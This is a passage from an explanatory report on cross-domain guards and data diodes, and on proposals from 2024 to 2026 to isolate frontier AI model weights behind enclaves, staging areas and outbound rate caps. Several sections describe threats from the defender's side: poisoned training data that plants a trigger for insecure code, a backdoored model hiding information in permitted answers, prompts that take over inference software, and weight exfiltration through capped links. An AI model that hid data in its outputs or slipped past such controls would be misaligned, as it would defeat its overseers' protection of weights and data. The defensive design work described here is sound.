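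A second filter adds little protection if it misses the same files as the first. Suppose each of two filters misses one malicious file in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one malicious file in 10,000 will get past both. If both use the same faulty code to open files, a file that gets past one will also get past the other, and the pair may still miss one in 100.

Designers also put one-way hardware between the stages of a guard. An attacker who takes over the first stage can then send data forward but can't see how the next stage responds, which makes it much harder to find a flaw by trial and error. The Australian guidance describes one such layout, the "diode sandwich", with an intermediate zone between two diodes.

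### A document's path through a modern guard

Suppose an engineer on an unclassified network sends a PDF manual to a colleague on a Secret network. A modern guard might handle it like this:

1. **End the protocol.** As with the ship's position report, the connection stops at the guard.
2. **Unpack the file.** Any files embedded in the PDF come out, and the guard treats each one separately.
3. **Convert it.** A program on the low side reads the PDF and writes its contents in a much simpler format, such as plain images of the pages. The guard discards the original.
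4. **Cross a diode.** Only the simple version travels to the next stage.
5. **Verify it.** A small checker confirms that the data fits the exact definition of the simple format. If it doesn't, the checker rejects it.
6. **Rebuild the file.** A program on the high side makes a new PDF from the verified data and delivers it over a new connection.

Everfox sells equipment that works this way. It extracts a description of a PDF, throws the original away and builds a new file from the description. Everfox claims this removes even attacks nobody has seen before. Another supplier, Glasswall, traces the "transform and verify" approach to a design published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in its paper *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*.

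The converter is the stage most exposed to attack because it has to open the original file. A malicious PDF might take control of it and make it send anything across the diode. The verifier guards against this by accepting only data in the simple format, so even a compromised converter can do little except send a false or distorted picture of a page. Everfox's claim is reasonable only if the verifier works correctly and the programs beyond it can safely handle everything it accepts.

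Converting a file to page images removes its searchable text, working forms and links. It also changes the file's bytes, so a digital signature on the original will no longer match. A recipient who needs proof of who wrote the manual has to rely on a separate check by the guard.

If a file fails a check during a manual import, staff should quarantine it until someone has reviewed it, according to the Information Security Manual of the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026).

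Conversion helps less with files leaving a sensitive network. It can remove old drafts and comments from a Secret report, but it will still copy the secrets on the page. The Australian manual says that a trustworthy person, such as the chief information security officer or a delegate, should review and authorise exports from Secret and Top Secret systems beforehand. The earlier Australian guidance warned that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or arrives more often.

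### Why a simple format is easier to check

A PDF reader has to handle fonts, compressed data, scripts and embedded files. Malware usually exploits a mistake in the code for one of these. A virus scanner looks for known malicious code or suspicious behaviour, so it can miss a new attack. No general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do.

A plain image can consist of only a width, a height and three colour values for each pixel. The checker confirms that the width and height are within set limits, then counts the remaining bytes and rejects the file if the number is wrong. An image of 1,000 by 800 pixels, for example, must have exactly 2,400,000 remaining bytes. Any colour value is allowed, and the format has no field for a script.

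Simple formats take up more space. An uncompressed A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch takes up about 11.6 million bytes, so a 100-page manual would take more than 15 minutes to cross at 10 megabits per second.

Structured text needs a slightly more complicated checker. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, by Cliche, Brock and colleagues, describes one for JSON, a common text format that marks out data with nested brackets. The checker reads one character at a time and keeps a list of open brackets. When it reaches a closing bracket, the last one on the list must be of the same kind. For example, after reading `{"depths":[4,7`, it will accept a square closing bracket but not a curly one.

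The researchers wrote the rules of JSON as a formal grammar, which software turned into a circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture. They tested messages of up to 1,472 bytes, ten times each. With the check on, the link carried up to 10 megabits per second. Checking cut the speed by at most 28% and added at most 407 microseconds of delay.

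Cliche and colleagues timed only valid messages, because the checker stops early on invalid ones, which would make it look faster. Their results therefore show that the checker is fast enough for short military messages, but provide little evidence of how well it resists attack. An FPGA is easier to change than an optical diode, so the site must control who can load a new configuration.

The grammar covers only the form of the message. A JSON checker will pass both `{"cargo":"rice"}` and `{"cargo":"missiles"}`. To block the second, the guard needs a rule about content, like the list of 40 approved ships in the earlier position report.

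### Two one-way paths can still leak

Many services need data to travel in both directions. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes separate import and export flows, with hardware enforcing the direction of each. Cliche and colleagues also used two opposite one-way links. With separate one-way paths, a fault in the import filters cannot send a file out through the import path.

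However, the import and export paths together form a loop, which gives malware a way out that it would not have with an inward diode alone. An attacker can try to send commands through the import path and receive results hidden in permitted exports.

The return path can be as small as the 21 or so hidden bits in the position report. At one report an hour, malware that controlled the report's values could send about 504 bits a day, almost enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. The diodes would still work correctly, because every report would travel in the permitted direction.

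Malware on the high side may also leak information by causing files to be accepted or rejected, much as it could by delaying acknowledgements. The JSON link raises a signal when it drops a message so that software can resend it. Before such a design is used between real networks, assessors would have to find out which side can see the signal and which can influence it.

### From the laboratory to the baseline list

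US agencies still prefer a cross-domain solution (CDS) from the NSA's baseline list to a new one. Adam says that a CDS already on the list is usually sufficient, either as it is or with new rules. He estimates that building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

New and modified systems go to a certified laboratory. The amount of testing depends on what has changed.

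| Test | What the testers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | Every feature, including those the customer won't use | A new guard |
| Delta assessment | Everything changed since the last test | A guard that now accepts images |
| Regression assessment | Repairs to problems found in an earlier test | A corrected image filter |
| Site-based assessment | The system where it will operate, or where staff configure it before delivery | A guard installed at a naval base |

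The examples in the table are illustrative. The NSA also has separate tests for rule sets and single components of a filter chain, so a maker may not have to repeat the full assessment for every change.

A guard on the baseline list still needs the site test and approvals that the 2015 defence instruction requires. Adam adds that the site must renew its accreditation every year.

In April 2026, the testing company NCC Group reported in *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* that a cross-domain platform from the British firm Acubed IT had met the NCSC's expectations for cyber resilience testing. The NCSC calls its method Principles Based Assurance. Acubed's chief executive said the work had made the product stronger and would help to sell it abroad.

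NCC Group published this case study about its own customer, so both companies had a commercial interest in a favourable account. The study is evidence that the product was assessed, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a capable attacker. It does not show that a government has accepted the risk of using the product on any network. A place on the US baseline would require a separate assessment under US rules.

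### British and Australian guidance

The NCSC used to judge a CDS against 13 principles, each describing protection against one type of attack. It developed them through pilots with public and private organisations and tests by commercial laboratories, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Assessors measured a system against every principle for a specific use, so a good result for importing documents did not apply to video calls.

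In May 2026, the NCSC changed its approach. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain security as a way of understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, "not just a single appliance which sits between two networks". Designers now start with the data a task needs and follow it from end to end. At each step, a function such as conversion or verification gives them more reason to trust the data.

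The guidance largely replaces the 13 principles for new designs, although the principles will remain part of Principles Based Assurance for some time. The NCSC is also retiring its original designs for importing and exporting data and plans to publish new ones, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. Companies such as Glasswall have cited the original import design when advertising their products. Buyers should ask how those products fit the new designs, although the retirement does not mean that converting and verifying files has stopped working.

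The Australian Cyber Security Centre still treats the CDS as a system with a definite boundary and warns against relying on it alone. It is stricter about when an organisation needs one. Connecting a Secret or Top Secret network without an assured CDS goes against the Information Security Manual, and the organisation does so at its own risk. The NCSC addresses a wider group, including any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer greatly from one. It assumes attackers can find or buy flaws unknown to the software's makers and combine several in one attack. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC also cited the use of AI to find weaknesses.

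Much of both agencies' technical advice overlaps, including recommendations to end network protocols at the boundary and convert files to safer forms. Britain's Ministry of Defence also centralises design decisions through its *Rule 9*, last updated in October 2023. A central architecture team owns the design of high-threat connections and can let others design lower-threat ones, subject to its approval.

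### Guards on shared computers

Most guards are separate boxes in secure rooms, which makes them awkward to use with cloud services. In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues proposed putting the high side, the low side and an optional guard on one computer. Each side runs in its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer. The virtual machines run on top of seL4, a very small operating system core whose code has been mathematically proven to match its specification.

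The prototype was a network sensor. Its low side collected unclassified traffic and passed it up to the high side, which used classified information to search it for signs of attack. Anything coming back had to go through a guard, which checked that data had not changed and filtered packets by properties such as source address.

Daughety and colleagues compared the upward path with an ordinary Linux program that used shared memory.

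| Task | Linux program | Virtualised system | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make data available to the high side | 404 million bytes per second | 327 million | 19.1% |
| Transfer and process the data | 214 million bytes per second | 151 million | 29.7% |

The measurements are not directly comparable with those of KSOS, the slow kernel-based system of the late 1970s, but they suggest that a verified kernel no longer has to make transfers unusably slow.

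The proof has limits, several of which the researchers acknowledged. It assumes that the hardware works as described and that the specification is correct. It does not cover timing, so the high side might still signal to the low side by changing how long operations take. The researchers knew of no way to prove that a particular seL4-based configuration was correct. They also had not verified seL4 together with the processor's memory encryption, which their design needs if the computer is in someone else's data centre. Their statement that verified code has no software vulnerabilities is therefore too strong for the complete system.

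The upward channel, described as a data diode, is a software setting. The virtualised system is easier to install in a cloud than an optical diode, but it requires trusting much more.

### A diode for about $70

Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built from two network converters and an optical splitter that cost about $70 on Amazon in spring 2025. The splitter sends the sender's light to the receiver and back to the sender, which replaces the third transceiver in Stevens's design. Electrical tape covers the receiver's transmit port.

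Most of their work concerned reliability. They sent one gigabit of random data through the diode 10,000 times for each group of settings and checked whether every bit arrived. For three programs, the table gives the fastest setting on Linux that had no failures. It also gives the only setting for netcat, a general-purpose tool that doesn't protect against lost data.

| Program | Protection against loss | Successful transfers | Average time |
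|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 seconds |
| UDPcast | 25% extra error-correction data | 100% | 3.98 seconds |
| lidi | 50% extra error-correction data | 100% | 1.61 seconds |
| pydiode | Sends everything twice | 100% | 2.35 seconds |

Story and den Besten wrote pydiode themselves. A run of 10,000 transfers without a failure is still statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 3,300.

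In tests of the simplest program on Linux, the receiving program caused 99.99% of the losses by reading data too slowly. Lost packets usually came in clusters, sometimes of around 100. In pydiode, the sender transmits a block of 100 packets and then repeats the block, so a short cluster is unlikely to destroy both copies of a packet.

Sending data more slowly did not always make transfers more reliable, contrary to earlier advice. When the same part of the receiving program read the data and wrote it out, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62% at 500 megabits per second. Using a separate part for writing solved most of the problem.

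The researchers tested only two kinds of computer. On the Apple machines, the operating system crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours in three long runs, which would be a serious obstacle to industrial use. They couldn't compare reliability with commercial products because vendors don't publish reliability figures.

The $70 price does not include the computers at each end, proxies for a site's existing software, technical support or a certificate. A commercial customer may be paying mainly for those. Story and den Besten showed that the one-way hardware is cheap, and their design suits teaching and trials. A US defence site could not put it straight onto a classified network, because a CDS must be on the baseline list first.

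### The cost of stricter rules

The Australian Cyber Security Centre expects a guard to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size. Sites need security-cleared staff, administrators who know the equipment, a protected supply chain, and secure transport and disposal. Operating systems and components also need replacing when their support ends. Adam suggests that building filters into FPGAs can lower long-term costs for many weapon systems, though someone must still design and test the filters.

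The harm from delay is harder to estimate. Sites have to patch a CDS regularly, but changes to it must go through the NSA's laboratory process. This testing keeps careless changes off classified networks, but it may also delay urgent repairs. If the official way to transfer files takes years to arrive, some staff will use removable media, which played a part in many of the known failures on isolated networks.

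Expensive tests probably also reduce the choice of suppliers, because a small company may have to pay for them before selling anything, while a large one can spread the cost over many sales. Daughety and colleagues complained that only a few companies offered these systems and that outsiders could not see the specifications or test results. Story and den Besten say that commercial diodes use incompatible software, so changing suppliers can mean replacing the programs on both sides of the diode.

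The rules also limit what people can send. Every new file type needs a converter, a simple format and a checker, and each adds code that could contain a mistake. The Australian guidance therefore treats a short list of permitted types as part of a good design. Plain text and images are easy to support, but engineering drawings and spreadsheets with working formulas are much less useful once a guard turns them into pictures.

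US officials have responded to the expense by pressing sites to replace their own guards with shared services run by specialist providers. One well-staffed service can afford better monitoring than dozens of small installations. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a large shared system is harder to check and gives attackers more connections to target, and a flaw in it could expose every organisation that uses it.

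## Proposals to keep frontier model weights behind guards, 2024 to 2026

Government agencies already run AI models on classified networks, and the weights arrive there in the same ways as other software. In 2024, researchers began proposing that developers also use isolation to protect their own weights from theft, a use that needs a different boundary.

### Models on classified networks

A person on a classified network cannot use a model that runs on a company's servers, because the question would have to leave the network. Some agencies instead install open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Tom Tapley's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article for Sonatype, which sells software-checking tools, describes how staff bring these models in. They download the model file from a public website and transfer it through a cross-domain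 solution, over a one-way link or, where the rules still permit it, on a disc or drive. They scan it for malware and confirm its type and origin.

The size of the weights is not a serious obstacle to sending them through a data diode. The two-terabyte model from the opening example would cross the 10-gigabit version of the Fox diode in about 27 minutes, although it would take 18 days over a 10-megabit link like those of the 1990s.

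Checking the weights is harder because the format has to allow any value for a weight. A guard can confirm that the file holds the right number of weights and matches the publisher's copy exactly, but it cannot tell whether someone has trained the model to misbehave when it reads a particular phrase. Tapley adds that almost no site keeps a lasting record of which version of a model entered which network, or checks where its training data came from. His employer sells products for this purpose, so he has an interest in stressing the gap.

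In June 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs networks for the US military, announced that it now had approval to use a cross-domain solution to move software from unclassified to classified systems. Until then, staff had often burned the software onto CDs and carried it across (DISA, 2025). The approval was for software in general rather than AI models.

With an open-weight model, the boundary protects the agency's data, since the weights are already public. In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) likewise argue for air-gapped language models from the user's perspective, citing concerns about privacy and control of data.

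A network holds two owners' confidential information when a company supplies a model whose weights it keeps secret, as OpenAI agreed to do in January 2025 for a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory wants to keep its data from everyone outside, including OpenAI, and OpenAI wants to stop anyone, including the laboratory's staff, from copying the weights. A boundary around the network protects the data and the weights from outsiders, but OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory's vetting and its rules on removable media to stop an employee from copying the weights to a drive.

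Models also go out of date quickly. According to Tapley, a site with a weekly transfer routine can repair a faulty component in days, while one that treats each transfer as exceptional may take three months. US policy, by contrast, calls for fast access. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 promises national security staff the most capable models "without delay", according to Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*. Ondrejka's company sells AI planning software to military commands and would benefit from faster access.

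### RAND's security levels

The proposals to protect a developer's own weights start from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to attack an AI developer and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the level below. Roughly, a developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop organised criminals and many insiders, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop a leading state that had made the theft a top priority.

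Some of these attacks work even against a disconnected network. Sella Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, lists several in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Attackers may find digital access to an air-gapped network or pick up signals that its equipment gives off. A prompt can also trigger a flaw that makes the model's software run the attacker's code. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the original model's answers and never touches the weights. A guard would pass those answers because the system exists to release them.

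AI developers were well short of SL5 when work on it began. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in a May 2025 talk that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND's guide to reaching SL3, contains 262 controls, which RAND researchers think a developer could put in place within six to 12 months.

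### The SL5 draft standard

The task force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. An edition updated on 4 June has 43 controls.

The draft adds to NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue US agencies use when they approve cross-domain solutions. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion and access to systems a state has built up over decades.

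The draft is written for an AI company close to automating its own research. It argues that, at that stage, a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for the fees customers pay, which explains why the draft makes so little provision for customers.

The company's secure network, called the SL5 Network, is used for training, research and internal use of the models. It has no connection to any outside network and no part the public can reach. It can cover several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, as long as every site meets the same physical rules. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link between sites, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

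Weight enclaves inside this network hold the protected weights and any system that must read them directly, such as those that train and run the model. Other work stays outside the enclaves but within the secure network.

The draft's outer boundary is stricter than those at most classified sites. It bans all external links, whereas a Secret network can exchange messages with an unclassified one through an approved guard. Taken literally, the ban rules out even a diode that only lets data in from the internet. The draft includes NIST's controls on human review, AC-4(9), and on searching for forbidden content, AC-4(15), but not AC-4(7), which requires hardware that enforces one-way flow. Since this version covers only part of the eventual standard, a later one might add AC-4(7).

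### Screening data on the way in

Even an isolated AI company needs new data from outside. Under the draft, all of it first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools scan it for content that could harm a model or the data centre, and only data that passes moves inward. Anything suspicious stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it. The company can have people review all the quarantined data or only a sample.

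Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how the data would be transferred. With external links banned, it would presumably have to be carried on drives at some point. The staging area would then serve as an import guard without a network connection.

Its filters have a harder task than a guard that converts a PDF, because an attacker can poison training data through the words themselves rather than the file's structure. For example, the attacker might publish thousands of ordinary-looking web pages that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears. A checker that only confirms that the text is valid would pass every page.

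The tools therefore must search for signs of harm, as early guards did with free text. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They ask companies to fund research into better methods but do not assume that it will succeed.

Human review cannot make up for the tools' errors at this scale. If a company imported ten billion documents and the tools flagged one in 1,000, spending a minute on each flagged document would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Checking a sample of them would show how often the tools raise false alarms, but most flagged documents would go unchecked, and nobody would look at those the tools missed.

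The draft requires a company to record which version of the detector screened each item, so that it can rescreen old data when the tools improve. The company can also test the finished model for odd behaviour, but a test that doesn't include the trigger will miss the behaviour it sets off. If poisoned data did get through, the model itself could become the malware on the high side, hiding information in permitted answers much as malware could hide it in the ship's position reports.

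### How a weight enclave works

The enclave boundary is less absolute than the outer one. Thiergart and colleagues call enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but they also expect that staff will send in code and that programs elsewhere on the network will send requests to the model. An enclave that answers such requests has a network connection, so it is not strictly air-gapped, and its boundary works more like a guard.

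Three things cross that boundary:

- **Code going in.** Staff must test and digitally sign every program first, and the enclave runs only approved programs. Nobody may write or change code in a live session inside it.
- **Requests going in.** A researcher or another program asks the model a question through a fixed interface.
- **Answers coming out.** They pass through hardware that limits the rate of all outgoing data.

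The limit applies regardless of content and relies on the weights being far larger than the answers. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set its size. To save capacity, they suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. The most capable model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out.

A limit on how fast data can leave an enclave protects smaller secrets less well than it protects model weights. Thiergart pointed out in 2025 that a valuable research idea may take up only a few lines of code. Such an idea could leave an enclave in a second, in a message that looks like an ordinary answer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues treat these ideas as a separate problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Protecting them against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive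 vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

### Training at more than one site

Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted drives. These restrictions could prevent training one model across several data centres.

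During training, computers repeatedly calculate small changes to the weights and share them. Two sites that shared changes every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times a day. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites instead exchanging drives once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Each site would then work for a day without seeing the other's progress, and whether the resulting model would be as good is an open research question.

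The alternative is a fast encrypted link between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether such a link could resist attacks by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they have asked outside experts for evidence.

Carrying data on drives brings back the dangers of removable media. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but a 256-bit key is small enough to get out through the outbound limit almost immediately, and a thief with both would have the model. The draft therefore requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights. Splitting a key between them is one technical way to enforce this.

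### Vetting and approval without a government

In the US defence system, the official responsible for one network cannot approve a risky connection alone, because a separate body weighs the risk to everyone else. Under the draft, the chief security officer or site security manager certifies the secure building, and that person works for the company that wants the site to open. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how much less private self-certification is worth than a government's approval.

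Companies face the same difficulty in vetting staff, because they cannot search intelligence records as a government can. The task force proposes five sensitivity levels for staff, with background checks and monitoring that increase at each level. The highest levels require interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest substitute the private sector can manage, but doubt that it is enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws.

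Thiergart said in 2025 that the US security clearance process is too slow for the AI industry and that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Some of these non-citizens would be hard to replace. She wanted a new form of vetting that they could pass.

The draft's rules may be awkward to apply. People can use the secure network only in a "Red Zone", a shielded room or building without wireless devices. Only people cleared to the highest sensitivity level may be there without an escort, and two of them must always be present. A company would have to clear nearly all its researchers to the top level or pay cleared colleagues to accompany them. Either choice would make the five levels less useful.

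The NSA certifies network encryption devices that meet a higher standard than the commercial ones in the draft, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them.

### What isolation would cost researchers

Engineers at AI companies are used to changing a program and seeing the result within minutes. Inside an enclave, they would have to submit every change for testing and signing. The draft limits this delay by allowing untested code elsewhere on the secure network. An AI model can design an experiment and run it in a confined environment outside the enclave, where the experiment's code has few privileges and no access to protected weights.

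That would not help researchers who need the weights themselves to study a model's internal workings. Much of that work involves exploring the weights line by line in a live session, which they could not do.

Thiergart thought that few leading engineers would move to a remote desert site, and that splitting information into compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would make companies too slow to compete. Allowing secure offices in cities answers the first objection but not the second, and anyone who needs the network still couldn't work from home.

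The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues for starting early, because productivity would suffer much more if a company waited until security became critical and then forced its engineers onto whatever tools it could assemble quickly. Its suggestions include opening an office for people who prefer to work from home. The post offers an opinion, without evidence of how much the change would reduce productivity, but the reasoning is sound for buildings and hardware, which nobody can improvise in a few months.

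No reliable price exists for the whole design. The draft calls for shielded rooms and equipment racks, guarded entrances, duplicate encryption devices, vetting staff and tamper-resistant chips. These take years to prepare, so the task force's six-month target is plausible only for a company that has already done most of the building work.

### RAND's inference data centre

Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a company could offer inference (running a trained model to answer questions) at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) answers that it could for a limited set of users.

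RAND's design is for a building that only runs finished models. It divides the building's systems into partitions and joins them with data diodes. Messages between partitions use formally verified protocols, which, like seL4, come with a mathematical proof. The design protects users' questions as well as the weights, so it suits cases where the user and the developer both have secrets.

Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a security consultant, had described similar choices five months earlier. They used a method for analysing safety that starts from the losses an organisation cannot accept and works back to the design. They listed every step in running a data centre and cut those they could do without. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, ended up with these decisions:

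| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| How quickly must it respond? | Delays and interruptions are acceptable |
| What software and connections? | Fixed software, no networking |
| Standard or special equipment? | Custom equipment for one purpose |
| What may people bring in? | Only restricted items |
| Who works on site? | As few people as possible |

They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited value. A system that does less offers an attacker fewer ways in.

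### One query, step by step

Suppose an emergency agency wants advice on moving patients out of a flooded hospital. A data centre with RAND's components could handle the question like this:

1. **Prepare the query.** Software at the agency turns the question into a list of numbers that stand for words and parts of words. It adds a serial number and the length.
2. **Send it through the inward diode.** The sender gets no confirmation, so it sends the query twice.
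3. **Check the form.** A small checker inside confirms that the length is right and that the model's vocabulary includes every number. It does not judge what the question means.
4. **Run the model.** The partition with the weights writes an answer. It can't look anything up on the internet or use an outside tool.
5. **Check the answer.** Another checker accepts only one answer for each serial number, in the same simple format and below a maximum length.
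6. **Send it through the outward diode.** The agency's software turns the numbers back into words.
7. **Ask again if necessary.** If nothing arrives within an hour, the agency sends the question under a new serial number.

The two diodes form a loop, as in any two-way cross-domain solution. An attacker who finds a prompt that takes control of the model's software could still send data out through the answers, but the checker would limit the attacker to correctly formed answers of a fixed maximum length, sent only in response to a question.

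A mathematical proof could cover that restriction by showing that, whatever the query contains, the partition with the weights can never cause more than one answer of the permitted length to leave. It could not show that the advice about the hospital is correct or that its wording hides no data. It could also have the same gaps over hardware and timing as the seL4 proof.

A delay of a few minutes matters little to someone who wants a written plan, but far more to an AI agent that takes many small steps outside the data centre. If an agent needed 200 exchanges and each took two minutes to cross the boundary, the crossings alone would take more than six and a half hours. Putting the agent's tools inside the data centre would remove the delay, but each tool would add code that engineers had to check.

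RAND accepts that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such data centres for national security, emergency response and trial projects. The clearest example of an unsuitable use is a public chat service, whose operator updates the software often and serves millions of people.

RAND also says these centres could be built today with proven technology. That is fair for the diodes, which agencies have used for decades, and for checkers of simple formats. The combination of the two is less proven, and RAND recommends detailed designs and prototypes as the next step. Thiergart and colleagues were more cautious about hardware, though their network must support training and research as well as inference.

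### Protecting weights inside the chip

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights from someone who controls a computer inside the building, which a guard at the building's edge does not do. It keeps the weights and the user's data encrypted until they reach a protected area of the processor, which can first prove to the sender what code it is running.

AI chips do not yet protect weights in memory as well as the SL5 draft requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends partly on a separate processor, and commercial products do not claim to resist physical attack. In a smaller-scale version of the cascade problem, an attacker might also combine several approved operations, each safe on its own, into a sequence that leaks the weights.

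*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes a proposal for a simpler chip that can only run models. The chip would write the weights once into a separate store, and fixed circuits would connect that store to the part that handles questions and answers. It would have no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights, and, as with a diode, no software setting could restore the missing function. Outside parties could check that a chip was genuine before loading weights onto it, so a company that supplied a secret model to a government laboratory could rely less on the laboratory's staff.

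### NIST's draft on AI data centres

The US government has begun drafting its own guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft from July, compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management.

The modelled data centre is an ordinary one, connected to outside networks. The storage zone often takes in data from outside and may share AI models with other organisations. Its systems can also fetch live information while a model is answering a question. The access zone handles outside users. In an SL5 network, the ban on external links would stop all of this except data intake through the staging area.

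The draft's scope is also narrower than the task force's, covering the computing environment but leaving buildings, staff and the supply chain to other work. NIST's guidance does not bind national security systems and is voluntary for private companies. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft shares responsibility among data centre operators, their customers and model owners, with more emphasis on the operators. Earlier NIST guidance became part of government contracts, and this guidance may eventually do so too. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026.

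The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, studied gaps in existing standards using a simpler case, a data centre that one company owns and uses only for training. It warned that other owners, hardware and uses such as inference would make the problem far more complicated.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What may enter | What may leave | Who approves | What it rules out or slows |
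|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a classified network | Weights and updates, after checks | Whatever the network's existing guards allow | The government's authorizing officials | Models on a company's servers; quick updates |
| SL5 Network | Data that has passed the staging area | Nothing over a network | The company's chief security officer or site security manager | Public service; working from home |
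| Weight enclave | Signed code and requests | Answers within the limit; encrypted drives | Two people for critical operations on weights | Live coding; training across sites |
| RAND's inference data centre | Questions and restricted physical items | Answers | Defence officials, if it joins a US military network | Training; quick updates; instant replies |
| NIST's model data centre | Users' requests and outside data | Answers, data and models | No set approval; the guidance is voluntary | Very little |

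Of the two strictest designs, the SL5 Network is for a company that develops models and uses them internally, and RAND's data centre is for an agency that wants to use a finished model from another developer. A company could use both, training a model on an SL5 Network and carrying a copy to an inference centre on encrypted drives. The weights would then need protection at both sites and in transit.

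### What developers have adopted

Several developers helped with the SL5 draft. Its acknowledgements list Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security executive. The acknowledgements state that those listed do not necessarily endorse the contents, so the names are evidence of interest but not commitment.

Anthropic has published work with the security company Pattern Labs on confidential inference, which Anthropic describes as one part of its effort to protect model weights. Confidential inference is used inside the data centre, and a company can adopt it while keeping its service connected to the internet. Irregular, whose chief executive helped write RAND's 2024 report, calls confidential computing promising for models with dangerous capabilities.

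Neither is a public promise to move weights onto an isolated network. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the current best practices of leading developers do not reach SL5, and unless developers change course, they probably won't reach it before AI systems can automate AI research. The institute hosts the task force and so has a stake in that warning. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the first year of the task force's target.

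## How fast weights could leak through a permitted link, 2024 to 2026

An inward diode alone cannot serve outside users, because their answers have to travel out. A thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, and a guard that inspects the answers cannot rule this out. An outbound cap, a physical limit on how many bits per second can leave the network, slows the theft even if nobody detects the hidden data. Stolen data has to share the capped link with real answers, so the protection depends on how long the weights would take to get out.

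### From upload limits to a hardware cap

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*, posted on a forum for AI safety researchers in February 2024, proposed limiting how much data can leave a developer's inference servers. Because model weights are so large, a tight enough limit might prevent an attacker from extracting them even after taking over every server. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also published the post on its blog as *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*.

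Greenblatt wanted several independent devices to measure traffic on the same outgoing cable, some of them made by unusual manufacturing processes in case the standard hardware contained a backdoor. The cable would also be slow, so that the weights could not leave quickly even if the monitoring failed. He also suggested making some incoming cables physically one-way but did not know how easy that would be. Australian defence scientists had built one-way links from off-the-shelf parts in the 1990s.

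He estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. These are rough guesses, as he wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold the company's model weights, but gives no figure for the rate. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It also called the controls a step towards air-gapped networks, which it thought might eventually be necessary.

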